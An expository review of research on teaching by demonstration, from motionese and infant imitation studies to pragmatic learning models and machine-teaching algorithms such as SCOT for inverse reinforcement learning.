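Someone playing on a grid can only choose which way to move, but someone teaching in person can also change how they perform each action. In 2002, Brand and colleagues called the way adults modify their actions for infants "motionese." According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, they asked mothers to demonstrate five unfamiliar objects either to their own infant or to another adult. The mothers came closer to the infants than to the adults and were more enthusiastic with them.

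*How infant-directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration* (2022) lists other differences found in this and later studies, including the size and speed of movements, the number of repetitions and how long parents display the effect of an action. Adults also pause before and after a task and emphasise where each movement begins and ends. Gärdenfors thinks this helps the child divide a continuous performance into separate steps. The review *InCHORRRuS* (2025) reports that parents mark these boundaries in several ways at once, for example by smiling.

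Some of this resembles the detours in the grid games. *Moving higher and higher* (2017) points out that a slow or curved reach can make its target more obvious. Repeating an action also gives the infant another chance to learn from it. But these changes may work just by directing attention. The same paper describes a study in which Nagai and Rohlfing used a computer model that picks out the most noticeable parts of a scene, based on colour, brightness, orientation, flicker and motion. They found that motionese could help a robot decide what to imitate even without information about the task or its goal. A parent who has learned that big, slow movements hold a baby's gaze could produce much of motionese without working out what the baby will infer.

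The mothers' study also makes a different comparison from the grid experiments. Both groups of mothers were demonstrating, so we can learn from it how people adapt a lesson to an infant, but not how teaching differs from just doing something. Researchers have also been much vaguer about infant-directed action than about infant-directed speech, which they have described well (Rohlfing et al., 2022).

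The closest thing to a comparison of showing and doing outside the laboratory is a study of monkeys. *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* (2009) describes long-tailed macaques that floss their teeth with hair. Mothers spent about the same total time with the hair whether or not their infant was nearby, but when the infant was there, they paused more, repeated the action more often and kept going longer in each bout.

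The mothers' pauses and repetitions look a lot like what human parents do, but they are not good evidence that the mothers were planning for their infants' beliefs, because an infant within arm's reach might just have distracted them. If an animal can pause and repeat actions without reasoning about what an observer thinks, the same behaviour in people is weak evidence of such reasoning. The risky jumps are more convincing because they are a poor choice for a teacher who ignores how the observer will interpret them.

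### Planning for beliefs or following rules of thumb

The grid-game comparisons tested belief-directed planning only against not teaching at all. A simple rule such as "step on every safe colour before you finish" would produce many of the same paths in the tile game without requiring anyone to calculate a learner's beliefs.

Brain imaging suggests that people keep track of learners' beliefs when they teach. *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs* (2023) reports that activity in areas specialised for social information varied with how strongly the learner should believe the correct answer. These areas included the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain on each side. But the finding does not show how people use learners' beliefs to choose what to demonstrate.

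People may not all change their demonstrations in the same way. In *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, Harootonian et al. (2024) found that some people consistently reasoned about the learner and planned ahead, while others relied on simpler rules of thumb. The tile game may have contained a similar mixture. The improvement from belief-directed planning averaged 13.5 per person in the showing group, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the model helped much more with some people than with others. The average weight on belief, 5.31, may therefore not describe any particular teacher.

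Even teachers who think about the learner may not choose the examples that the models rate highest. Ham et al. (2025) had people teach short patterns by making "necklaces", sequences of two kinds of bead written as 0 and 1. To teach the patterns 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, whereas the standard teaching model rated 1000000101 higher. People's examples were generally simpler than the model's, and adding a penalty for complexity to the model did not fully remove this difference. A model that favored simple necklaces without accounting for the learner did worse than the standard one.

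People seem to think about what the learner will infer, but not in quite the way the model describes. Their choices may also be better than the model's, since learners in this study did best with necklaces made by people. The researchers conclude that the standard models miss some of the expectations human teachers have about how learners interpret examples.

### When teachers misjudge the learner

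Teachers in the tile game had practised with every reward function the learner might consider. Outside such games, a teacher has to guess which possibilities a learner is considering, and people can be bad at this.

Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, told 20 people how a machine worked. It had five blocks, A to E, and lit up whenever B and E were both on top, regardless of the other blocks. Each person had to choose 3 to 20 examples to teach someone who knew nothing about the machine. They chose 8.2 on average and rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7. The researchers then showed each teacher's examples to ten learners and asked them to predict what the machine would do with each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks.

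Half of the 200 learners made more than one mistake. They got 70.6 per cent right on average, which Aboody and colleagues take as a sign of partial understanding because it is well above 50 per cent. But the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations, so someone who answered "off" every time would score 74 per cent. These learners may therefore have understood less than Aboody and colleagues suggest.

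In their explanations, 42 learners recognised that a particular combination of blocks mattered but named the wrong one. Another 45 described a different kind of rule, for instance that the distance between the blocks mattered or that their letters had to spell an English word. The teachers knew the answer depended on which blocks were present, and apparently did not think to rule out the alternatives.

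To check whether the examples were at fault, Aboody and colleagues gave them to a simulated learner. When the simulation included only 30 simple rules involving one or two blocks, the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers raised the probability of the right rule above 95 per cent. When it included 120 rules, including ones like "B together with either E or C", only 5 teachers' examples did so. The teachers had chosen sensible examples for a learner who considers fewer rules than real learners do.

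A follow-up experiment tested this explanation with 200 new learners and the same examples. These learners first saw two other machines that worked by combinations of blocks, which gave them a better idea of what kind of rule to expect. They scored 92 per cent on average, and 75 per cent of them described the rule correctly, up from 52 per cent. Explanations of the wrong kind fell from 45 to 7.

These teachers could not find out when learners were confused, and neither could the demonstrators in the grid games. People do better when they can find out what a learner knows. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, Chen, Palacci and colleagues ran two online experiments with 312 adults and found that teachers consider learners' background knowledge when choosing examples and adjust those examples in response to feedback. The two studies are compatible because people can adapt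 to a learner but may not notice that they need to without feedback.

The teachers in the grid games and the block task were all online workers, each teaching a stranger through a screen. Aboody and colleagues doubt that laziness explains the failures in their study, since most teachers gave more examples than they had to. But they acknowledge that the online format may have prevented some kinds of example. With a real machine on the table, a teacher might have moved the blocks around to show that their positions didn't matter.

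In the grid experiments, the teacher and learner also saw the same colours in the same places, which is not always possible in real lessons. *Show or Tell?* (2020) tested what happens when the two see things differently, using a cooperative game in which some people taught with words and others by demonstration. The mismatch harmed teaching with words more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

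## What people learn from watching someone who is teaching

A teacher's demonstration can help a watcher in two ways. The actions may be better evidence, as when a player takes a detour over safe tiles. A watcher who knows that the player is teaching can also conclude more from the same actions, as a pragmatic learner does. To measure each effect, researchers must vary the demonstration separately from whether the watcher knows the player is teaching.

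### Better evidence or a better interpretation

Ho and colleagues showed new participants recordings from the tile and jumper games. Some observers watched players who were only doing the task, and others watched players who were showing it. In each group, the researchers told some observers that the player was trying to communicate and told the others nothing about the player's intentions.

In the tile game, each observer watched one demonstration, judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence. Watching someone who was showing the task multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, and knowing that the player meant to communicate multiplied them by about 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80 per cent of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, the first effect would raise accuracy to 86 per cent, or 6 to 1, and the second would raise it to 82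 per cent.

A showing demonstration raised people's confidence by 3.3 points, and being told that the demonstrator was teaching raised it by 3.6. But being told this improved their accuracy much less than a showing demonstration did.

The figure of 1.14 may understate how much people gain from reading a demonstration as a lesson, because the other observers could guess from clues in the recordings that the player was teaching. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer who was unsure whether the player meant to inform anyone, and the simulation gave that intention a higher probability for players in the showing group.

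In the jumper game, 320 observers each watched one partner play 16 rounds and judged after each round whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The odds of a correct answer were 2.31 times as high when the partner was showing the task rather than just doing it, according to the paper, although its printed coefficient implies about 2.46. Knowing about the partner's intent had no detectable effect on observers' accuracy (p = .90) or confidence.

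Ho and colleagues suggest that interpretation mattered less here because there were only two possible answers, compared with eight reward functions in the tile game, and because the demonstrations differed so much that interpretation could add little. Observers also saw the same partner many times, so those who were told nothing about intent had more chances to work it out. In both games, adults benefited more from a better demonstration than from knowing its purpose.

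### Lighting a lamp with your head

Experiments with infants and children can isolate interpretation more cleanly, because an adult can perform the same action with or without signs of teaching. One line of research began in 2002, when Gergely, Bekkering and Király found that 69 per cent of 14-month-olds copied an adult who lit a lamp with her forehead while her hands were free, but only 21 per cent did when her hands were occupied. The infants seemed to recognise that an adult with occupied hands had to use her head, but this doesn't explain why so many in the other group copied a clumsy method when they could have used their own hands.

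Király, Csibra and Gergely proposed in *Beyond rational imitation* (2013) that infants copy the method because they think the adult is teaching them. They tested 69 infants of the same age in four groups. The adult's hands either rested on the table or held a blanket around her shoulders. For half the infants, she made eye contact and called their names. The other half were playing with a parent about two metres away, and she used a buzzer to get their attention without looking at them.

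Ten minutes later, the infants had 20 seconds with the lamp. Of the infants the adult had addressed, more used their heads if her hands had been free than if they had not (p = .018). The infants she had ignored showed no detectable difference (p = .489). With only about 17 infants in each group, the second result is weak evidence that her hands made no difference, but the contrast between the addressed and ignored infants was itself significant (p = .012).

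All the infants used their hands first, so the imitators already knew an easier way to light the lamp. They also copied the movement only loosely. Of the 28 who imitated, only three began by touching the lamp with their forehead. The others used their mouth, nose or cheek, or just brought their head close to it. Király and colleagues conclude that these infants had learned the goal of making contact between head and lamp, and found their own ways to achieve it.

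A second experiment, with 45 infants, tested whether infants imitated the adult only to please her. After a week's delay, they copied the head touch about as often when she was absent as when she was there. Far fewer copied her when she stopped two centimetres short of the lamp and it stayed dark, even though she addressed them in the same way. The action therefore had to have an effect, as well as come from a friendly adult.

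Other researchers dispute that infants reason about the adult's choice at all. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) changed how noticeable the action's surroundings were and got the opposite of the usual pattern. They think a distracting context makes infants less likely to copy the head touch. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* also reports that infants imitated the head touch without evidence of rational inference. Király and colleagues reply that the blanket should have been just as distracting when the adult ignored the infants, yet it made a difference only when she addressed them. This answers the simplest version of the distraction theory well, but the basic finding is less secure than its fame suggests.

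### Why a pragmatic learner takes odd actions seriously

Ho and colleagues used their model to explain the lamp results. A literal learner who sees someone light the lamp with their head may conclude either that this is the best way to light it or that the person chose badly. A pragmatic learner may also conclude that the person did it to teach them that this is the way to light the lamp. That makes the pragmatic learner more confident that using the head is best, because a helpful teacher wouldn't deliberately suggest something false.

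An invented example shows how the strengthening works. Suppose an infant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that using the head is the proper way to light the lamp. An adult who is only lighting the lamp would use their head 80 per cent of the time if this were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. After seeing the adult use their head, a literal learner should be 47 per cent sure that it is the proper way.

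Now suppose the adult is a teacher who follows the showing rule from the 2016 model with $\alpha = 5$. This teacher would use their head only 4 per cent of the time if it were not the proper way, because doing so would mislead the infant. A pragmatic learner who sees the teacher use their head should therefore be 71 per cent sure that it is the proper way. But a teacher with $\alpha = 1$ would use their head 35 per cent of the time in the same case, and the learner should then be only 23 per cent sure. Knowing that someone is teaching strengthens a conclusion only if the teacher chooses demonstrations carefully enough.

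When an adult whose hands are occupied lights a lamp with their head, this gives little evidence about whether heads work better than hands, but it does suggest that the lamp is worth lighting. A pragmatic learner becomes more confident of this and lights the lamp in the easiest way, by hand. The model therefore predicts that teaching increases copying of the head action when the adult's hands are free and reduces it when they are occupied.

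### Magnetic blocks and banana peelers

The same account describes an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), in which three- and four-year-olds watched an adult tidy a table. During the tidying, a wooden block called a "blicket" ended up on some paperclips, which stuck to it. For some children, the adult seemed to drop the block by accident and said "Oops!" For others, the adult placed it there deliberately, either while paying no attention to the child or after saying, "Look, watch this". The children then received paperclips and more blickets, but these blickets were not magnetic.

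The four-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" explored these blickets for longer and tried harder to pick up paperclips with them than children in the accidental and deliberate conditions, who did not differ detectably from each other. Ho and colleagues explain these results by assuming that the children thought the adult was trying to tidy up. Putting a block on paperclips doesn't help with tidying, so a literal learner treats it as a mistake whether or not the adult's hand slipped. A pragmatic learner sees it as a deliberate lesson about blickets, so expects other blickets to be magnetic too.

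The three-year-olds did not show this pattern. But in *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization*, Butler and Tomasello (2016) report that younger children do use signs of teaching, along with language, when they generalise. Children may not need teaching to generalise. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) point out that in some contexts children treat almost any confident, deliberate use of a new object as the right way to use it. They suggest that teaching makes children rely more strongly on such conclusions, which is close to what the model predicts.

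Hernik and Csibra (2015) studied how long infants retain such conclusions. Their videos showed a person briefly covering a banana with an upturned flower pot. One colour of pot seemed to peel the banana, and the other seemed to put its skin back on. The infants then saw each pot in use without seeing how the banana looked beforehand. If they had learned what each pot did, they should be surprised and look longer when a pot produced the wrong result.

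| Training video | Infants' response to the wrong result |
|---|---|
| Person addresses the infant, banana changes | Looked longer throughout the test |
| Person addresses the infant, banana stays the same | No detectable difference |
| Person does not address the infant, banana changes | Looked longer only in the first test trials |

In the model, a literal learner who sees the banana change forms a weak belief that the pot is a peeler, and contrary evidence soon overturns it. A pragmatic learner, who thinks the person wanted to teach that the pot is a peeler, keeps the belief longer. When the banana stays the same, neither learner forms the belief, so teaching can't strengthen it.

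All three are models of results that other researchers had already published. Ho and colleagues had to decide which explanations the children considered and how likely each one was. They report that the patterns in the lamp and block experiments held up under a range of settings. This shows that pragmatic reasoning could produce the results, but a simpler process might too. For example, children might remember the magnetic block better only because an adult's "Look, watch this" made them pay closer attention.

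*Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* (Pomiechowska and Csibra, 2022) tested a related prediction made in advance. Infants saw a hand either point at or grasp one of two unfamiliar objects, then heard a new word. They linked the word to the object after pointing but not after grasping, although both actions drew their attention to it. They did make the link after a grasp if a communicative signal came first. This suggests that one-year-olds can interpret the same movement differently depending on whether it seems intended for them, as the model requires.

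### Copying steps that do nothing

A learner who assumes that every odd step has a reason will also copy steps that have none, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. Buchsbaum and colleagues (2011) offered a rational explanation for it, and found that both teaching and statistical evidence influence which parts of a sequence children copy. If a knowledgeable teacher taps a box before opening it, the tap may be necessary for a reason the child can't see.

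There are at least three other explanations for why children copy unnecessary steps. Some researchers think children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result. Others think children copy to bond with the adult, or because they think the extra steps are social rules. Király and colleagues cite a study by Kenward (2012) in which preschoolers copied actions they had already found to be unnecessary. This is hard to explain if children copy only to learn how an object works, but they could still be learning from a teacher, since a teacher can also convey a rule.

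If over-imitation depends on thinking that the adult is teaching, signs of teaching should increase it. Wang and Meltzoff (2020), in *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children*, tested this with 210 four-year-olds in Xuzhou. An adult performed three unnecessary acts on each of four objects before producing the desired result. For example, she stroked a doorbell with a makeup brush before ringing it. With some children she smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly, and with others she looked only at the object and spoke in a neutral voice. Some children also played with each object before her demonstration.

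| Average number of unnecessary acts (out of 12) | With signs of teaching | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Child had not played with the objects | 10.26 | 9.36 |
| Child had played with the objects | 8.95 | 8.90 |

Children who saw no demonstration performed 4.71 of these acts on average, so those who saw one were clearly copying. But the signs of teaching made no significant difference (p = .175). Letting the children play first reduced copying, perhaps because they had formed their own ideas about how to use the objects.

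Wang and Meltzoff suggest that these signals may matter less in China, where parents don't usually rely on them when teaching. However, they didn't test Western children with the same procedure, and they cite other studies in which Western three- and five-year-olds copied adults who gave no such signals. The neutral condition may also have looked like a lesson, because the adult told the children they would play a game in which she would go first and they would go next. Children in every demonstration group copied most of the acts, which left limited room for signs of teaching to increase copying.

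### Exploring less after a lesson

Learners can also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, reasoned that a helpful teacher who knew everything a toy could do would demonstrate all of it. Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to squeak only or to squeak and light up. Seeing someone discover the squeak by accident doesn't change those odds. But if a teacher would show an existing light nine times out of ten, a child whose teacher demonstrates only the squeak should be 91 per cent sure that there is no light.

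The researchers built a toy that squeaked, lit up, played music and contained a hidden mirror, and gave it to preschoolers in science museums. In the first experiment, an adult taught one group of children about the squeak. She gave a second group the same lesson but broke off because she had forgotten to write something down. With a third group, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident. A fourth group saw the toy but not the squeak. The adult then encouraged all the children to find out how the toy worked.

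A second experiment tested whether the lesson had to be directed at the child. Some children overheard the adult teaching another child or their own parent, and others heard the adult say that she liked to make the toy squeak.

| What the child saw | Children | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) | Share of playing time spent on the squeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
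| Complete lesson | 25 | 4.00 | 0.72 | 68% |
| Interrupted lesson | 20 | 5.30 | 1.30 | 53% |
| Accidental discovery | 20 | 5.90 | 1.20 | 38% |
| No squeak | 20 | 6.15 | 1.15 | – |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| Lesson for the child | 16 | 3.13 | 0.50 | 52% |
| Lesson for another child | 16 | 3.94 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Lesson for the child's parent | 16 | 5.31 | 1.31 | 37% |
| Adult squeaking the toy for fun | 16 | 5.13 | 1.00 | 36% |

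Children explored less after a complete lesson, and did so again in the second experiment. The interrupted lesson is an important comparison because the adult spoke to the child in the same way but might have had more to show. Overhearing a lesson for another child also reduced exploration, perhaps because children assume that other children know about as much as they do. Overhearing a lesson for a parent didn't have this effect, although Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule out that children paid less attention to it.

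The statistical tests compare averages across several groups, so they don't show that a complete lesson differs from each alternative. In the first experiment, for instance, children played almost as long after a complete lesson (119 seconds) as after an accidental discovery (133 seconds).

*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025) describes a test with another toy that had four functions. Teaching made preschoolers explore the target function more deeply, but they tried fewer other actions only when the instruction included a demonstration of that function. This fits Bonawitz and colleagues' explanation, because children need to see a demonstration before they can infer anything from what it leaves out.

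Teaching directed children's exploration towards the lesson with both the squeaky toy and the magnetic blocks. Children with the toy concentrated on the squeak. Although four-year-olds explored the blocks more after a lesson, they were trying to reproduce what the adult had taught them. Children miss more by exploring this way when the teacher has left more out.

### Showing compared with telling

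Teachers who can speak can also explain the task in words. Sumers and colleagues compared explanation with demonstration in the 2020 *Show or Tell?* experiment, which paired each learner with a teacher. Learners had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen and collect valuable objects. Each object's value depended on its colour and shape, which learners could see, but only teachers could see the values. After each round, the teacher either sent the learner chat messages or played the same round while the learner watched.

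Only some of the teachers could also see the colours and shapes. The table shows the average final scores of the 164 pairs in the analysis.

| Method | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also scored 59 on average, so chat didn't help when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. Teachers who could see the colours wrote messages such as "pink is high positive". The others had to refer to positions on the screen or to the learner's previous moves, and this was less useful when the next round had different objects. A teacher who demonstrates doesn't have to name anything, because the learner can see which objects the teacher collects and look for what they have in common.

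Words conveyed finer distinctions than demonstrations when the teacher and learner saw the same things. The researchers used the objects learners collected in the last three rounds to estimate what they had learned to value. Learners who watched demonstrations picked up the general rule that circles were good, but only those who chatted with a teacher who could see the colours gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles.

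The 2023 *Show or Tell?* study tested this difference by varying the complexity of the rule. Objects differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. The simplest rule involved one feature, such as "blue is good", and harder ones combined several. After ten rounds, 208 learners classified all eight possible objects. The fitted coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rule, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple.

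A second experiment, with 284 pairs, again hid the objects' features from some teachers. This severely impaired teaching with words but not by demonstration, which confirms the 2020 result with a different set of rules.

The demonstrations in these studies were not especially pedagogical. In the second experiment of 2023, 75 per cent of them earned the highest possible score, and most demonstrators in the 2020 study also played as well as they could. Their points didn't count in the 2020 game, so they could have collected a worthless object to teach the learner something without losing anything. The studies therefore mostly compare explaining a task with doing it well. Demonstrations planned around the learner's beliefs might have conveyed more, although eight seconds left little time for detours.

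With the more complex rule in the second 2023 experiment, demonstrators rated the game easy but their learners rated it difficult, which suggests that the learners had the harder job. When teachers used words instead, both they and their learners rated the game easy if both could see the features and hard if the teacher couldn't.

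## Algorithms that choose the most informative demonstrations

A computer can also choose demonstrations by searching for the smallest set that teaches the task, if it knows the reward function and how the learner will interpret each action. This is a form of *machine teaching*, which *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) describes as the inverse of machine learning. The teacher starts with the model it wants the learner to reach and works back to the examples that would lead the learner there.

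For a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning, they define the problem as

$$\min_{\mathcal{D}} |\mathcal{D}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Loss}(w^*, \hat{w}) \le \epsilon, \quad \hat{w} = \text{IRL}(\mathcal{D})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $w^*$ describes the true reward function and $\hat{w}$ describes the one the learner infers. The loss is how much worse the learner's policy is than the teacher's under the true reward function. The learner can infer any reward function that leads to equally good behaviour, even if it isn't the true one. Trying every possible set of demonstrations is impractical, since even 50 candidates can form about $10^{15}$ sets.

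### Starting where the decision is close

Suppose a delivery robot walks along a network of footpaths. It loses 1 point for each step and a further $m$ points for each mud tile it crosses. The learner knows everything except $m$, whose true value is 3.5. The robot can start from four places, and from each one it meets a single mud tile that it can cross or avoid.

| Start | Extra steps needed to avoid the mud | What the robot does | What this shows |
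|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Goes round | m ≥ 1 |
| B | 2 | Goes round | m ≥ 2 |
| C | 4 | Crosses | m ≤ 4 |
| D | 6 | Crosses | m ≤ 6 |

Demonstrations from B and C show that $m$ is between 2 and 4. After that, A and D add nothing, because any number between 2 and 4 is also between 1 and 6.

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, developed an algorithm that chooses starting points by how much they would teach. It estimates the learner's remaining uncertainty by drawing reward functions at random and counting how many fit the demonstrations so far. It then adds the demonstration that rules out the most reward functions, and repeats. If the learner initially thinks $m$ could be anything from 0 to 10, C rules out 60 per cent of the range and B rules out 20 per cent, so the algorithm picks C first and then B.

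They tested the algorithm on two maps with two tasks each. On one map, a robot could reach its goal over two kinds of terrain. When both terrains carried the same penalty, the algorithm started the robot at the furthest point from which the two routes were equally long. When one carried a higher penalty, it moved the start to the point where the longer route was only just worth taking. One demonstration was enough in both cases. The other map had two goals, and one demonstration was not enough, because a robot that walks to one goal may just be avoiding the other.

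A learner shown optimal demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do as well on the first map, and 8 times as many on the second. The random demonstrations were just as skilful, but most started where the right choice was obvious. Cakmak and Lopes also turned this idea into advice for human teachers.

Their paper includes a guarantee for the greedy choice, but states it in terms of the uncertainty that remains, which would imply that the greedy choice beats the best possible one. The proof makes sense if the guarantee is about the uncertainty removed instead. With the same number of demonstrations, the greedy algorithm rules out at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best set would. This guarantee is loose, because if the best set would rule out 99 per cent of the possibilities, the greedy one might still leave 37 per cent.

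Brown and Niekum found other problems with measuring uncertainty by volume. The algorithm stops when the volume falls below a threshold, and the right threshold differs from task to task. In the mud example, the remaining range can never be less than 20 per cent of the original, so the algorithm can never reach a threshold of 10 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it stops after C, when the learner still thinks that $m$ could be 1. A robot that believed $m$ was 1 would cross the mud at B and score 1.5 points less than if it went round.

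Ties cause a different error. Suppose that mud costs 2 points, which makes both routes from B equally good, and that the learner knows neither the cost of mud nor the cost of gravel. If the teacher demonstrates both routes, the learner can conclude that $m = 2$. On a graph of mud costs against gravel costs, the remaining possibilities form a line. A line has no area, so the algorithm calculates that no uncertainty is left, although the learner still knows nothing about the cost of gravel.

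### Turning actions into constraints

Brown and Niekum's own method, which doesn't measure volumes, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $w$ lists their weights. In the mud example, the features are steps and mud tiles, and their weights are $-1$ and $-m$. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds because the features can be complicated functions of the state.

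With such a reward, the value of an action depends only on how much of each feature it leads to. The *feature counts* $\mu^{(s,a)}$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the teacher's policy. If the teacher takes $a$, then $a$ must be at least as good as every alternative $b$:

$$w^\top \left( \mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)} \right) \ge 0$$

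At B, the robot's route has two more steps and one fewer mud tile than the alternative, so the inequality is $-2 + m \ge 0$. Each inequality restricts the possible weights to one side of a flat boundary, a region called a *half-space*.

The behavioural equivalence class of a policy is the region where all its half-spaces overlap. A set of demonstrations usually provides only some of these half-spaces, so the region where those overlap is at least as large. The lesson is complete when the two regions are the same.

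The paper illustrates this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is in the top left corner, and the cell next to it in the top row is grey. An agent that starts in the top right corner can go straight through the grey cell or take a longer route over white ones. If it takes the longer route, then with a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for the grey cell must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. A learner can work out the whole policy from this one demonstration. Another optimal demonstration, which starts from a different cell, shows only that grey is no better than white.

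### Choosing the smallest set

Brown and Niekum call their algorithm Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT. It has five steps:

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy and its feature counts.
2. Write down the half-space for every optimal action and every alternative to it, in every state.
3. Remove redundant half-spaces. For each one, the algorithm uses linear programming to check whether any weights could satisfy all the others and still violate it. If not, it drops that half-space.
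4. Generate candidate demonstrations by following the optimal policy from each possible start, and record which of the remaining half-spaces each candidate provides.
5. Pick the candidate that provides the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

In the mud example, the third step drops $m \ge 1$ and $m \le 6$, and the fifth step picks B and C. If a demonstration from a fifth starting point included both the choice shown in B and the one shown in C, SCOT would pick that single demonstration instead.

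Even after a complete lesson, a learner could settle on exactly $m = 2$. It would then value the two routes from B equally and might cross the mud. The paper's proof that the learner loses nothing excludes constant reward functions, but it should also exclude ties like this one.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state.

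| Method | Demonstrated actions | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31% | 568 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 19% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 s |
| SCOT without removing redundancy | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 s |
| Random optimal actions | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10% | 0 s |

The volume method used the fewest demonstrations because it stopped before the lesson was complete, and even randomly chosen demonstrations taught the learner better. Comparing SCOT with random choice is fairer because both used about 17 actions. Wrong actions fell from 10 per cent with random choice to less than 1 per cent with SCOT. But the learner lost little reward after random demonstrations, so most of its mistakes must have been minor.

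### What the guarantee covers

Finding the fewest demonstrations that provide every half-space is a *set cover* problem, and a greedy algorithm doesn't always find the smallest set. To see how far off it can be, suppose there are $n$ half-spaces to cover and the smallest possible set has $k$ demonstrations. At any stage, those $k$ demonstrations together cover all the remaining half-spaces, so at least one of them covers at least $1/k$ of the remainder. Each greedy choice covers at least that fraction too.

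After $k$ choices, at most $1/e$ of the half-spaces remain, so the algorithm has covered at least 63 per cent. This $1 - 1/e$ guarantee applies to a fixed number of demonstrations. To cover everything, the algorithm may need up to $k \ln n$ demonstrations, rounded up. If five demonstrations could cover 20 half-spaces, the first five greedy choices would cover at least 13, and the algorithm might need up to 15 to cover all 20.

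Brown and Niekum apply the first problem's guarantee to the second. They state that SCOT is a $(1 - 1/e)$-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. Taken literally, this would mean that SCOT could use fewer than the minimum. SCOT does eventually provide every half-space, but the correct bound on the number of demonstrations it uses is the logarithmic one.

Brown and Niekum also used SCOT to estimate the fewest questions that any learner choosing its own questions could need. On 100 random grids, a method that asks about the states where the learner risks losing the most came close to SCOT, while one that asks where the learner is most unsure ended up no better than asking at random. SCOT is a useful benchmark but not a strict lower bound, because its lessons may be longer than necessary.

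The guarantee also requires a learner who believes that the teacher never makes mistakes. For such a learner, one crossing of the mud at C proves that $m \le 4$ and a second adds nothing, so SCOT never repeats a demonstration. The loops in Ho and colleagues' tile game make sense only because their learner allows for mistakes.

### Adapting to the learner's progress

SCOT chooses all its demonstrations in advance. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with a driving instructor who notices that a student can't park and chooses the next exercise accordingly. After each demonstration, their learner raises the weight of features that appear more often in the demonstration than in its own behaviour, and lowers the weight of features that appear less often.

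They designed two teachers for this learner. The "omniscient" one has access to the learner's weights and update rule, so it can calculate where each demonstration would move the weights and choose the one that brings them closest to the target. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so each tenfold gain in accuracy takes about the same number of extra demonstrations. This requires the teacher to always have a demonstration that pushes the weights in nearly the right direction, and the learner to be able to represent the task.

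The "black-box" teacher has no access to the learner's weights or update rule. After every five lessons, it tests the learner from each starting point to estimate what the learner would do. It picks the demonstration whose reward differs most from the reward the learner would get.

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested both teachers in a driving simulation with 40 lanes. The learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones. The black-box teacher mostly chose lanes with grass, pedestrians or a carpool lane, which the learner did not yet know how to handle. Both teachers taught the learner much faster than one that chose demonstrations at random.

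The black-box teacher failed when the learner couldn't represent the task. In another version of the simulation, driving in the carpool lane earned 1 point but lost 5 if police were present. A learner that gives each feature a fixed value and adds them up can't express this rule. Because the learner kept losing points in these lanes, the teacher kept demonstrating them, although the learner made no progress. This learner performed worse overall than one taught with random demonstrations. It improved once the researchers gave it a more flexible reward function.

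Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, found a simpler rule for ordering lessons. They define the difficulty of a demonstration for an agent as one divided by the probability that the agent would act that way. The teacher picks the demonstration that is hardest for the learner relative to its difficulty for the teacher:

$$\xi_t = \arg\max_{\xi} \prod_{\tau} \frac{\pi^{E}(a_\tau \mid s_\tau)}{\pi^{L}_t(a_\tau \mid s_\tau)}$$

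Here $\pi^E$ is the teacher's policy and $\pi^L_t$ is the learner's current policy. Suppose one demonstration has probability 0.9 under the teacher's policy and 0.3 under the learner's, a ratio of 3. Another has probabilities 0.5 and 0.05, a ratio of 10. The teacher picks the second, although its own policy is less likely to produce it.

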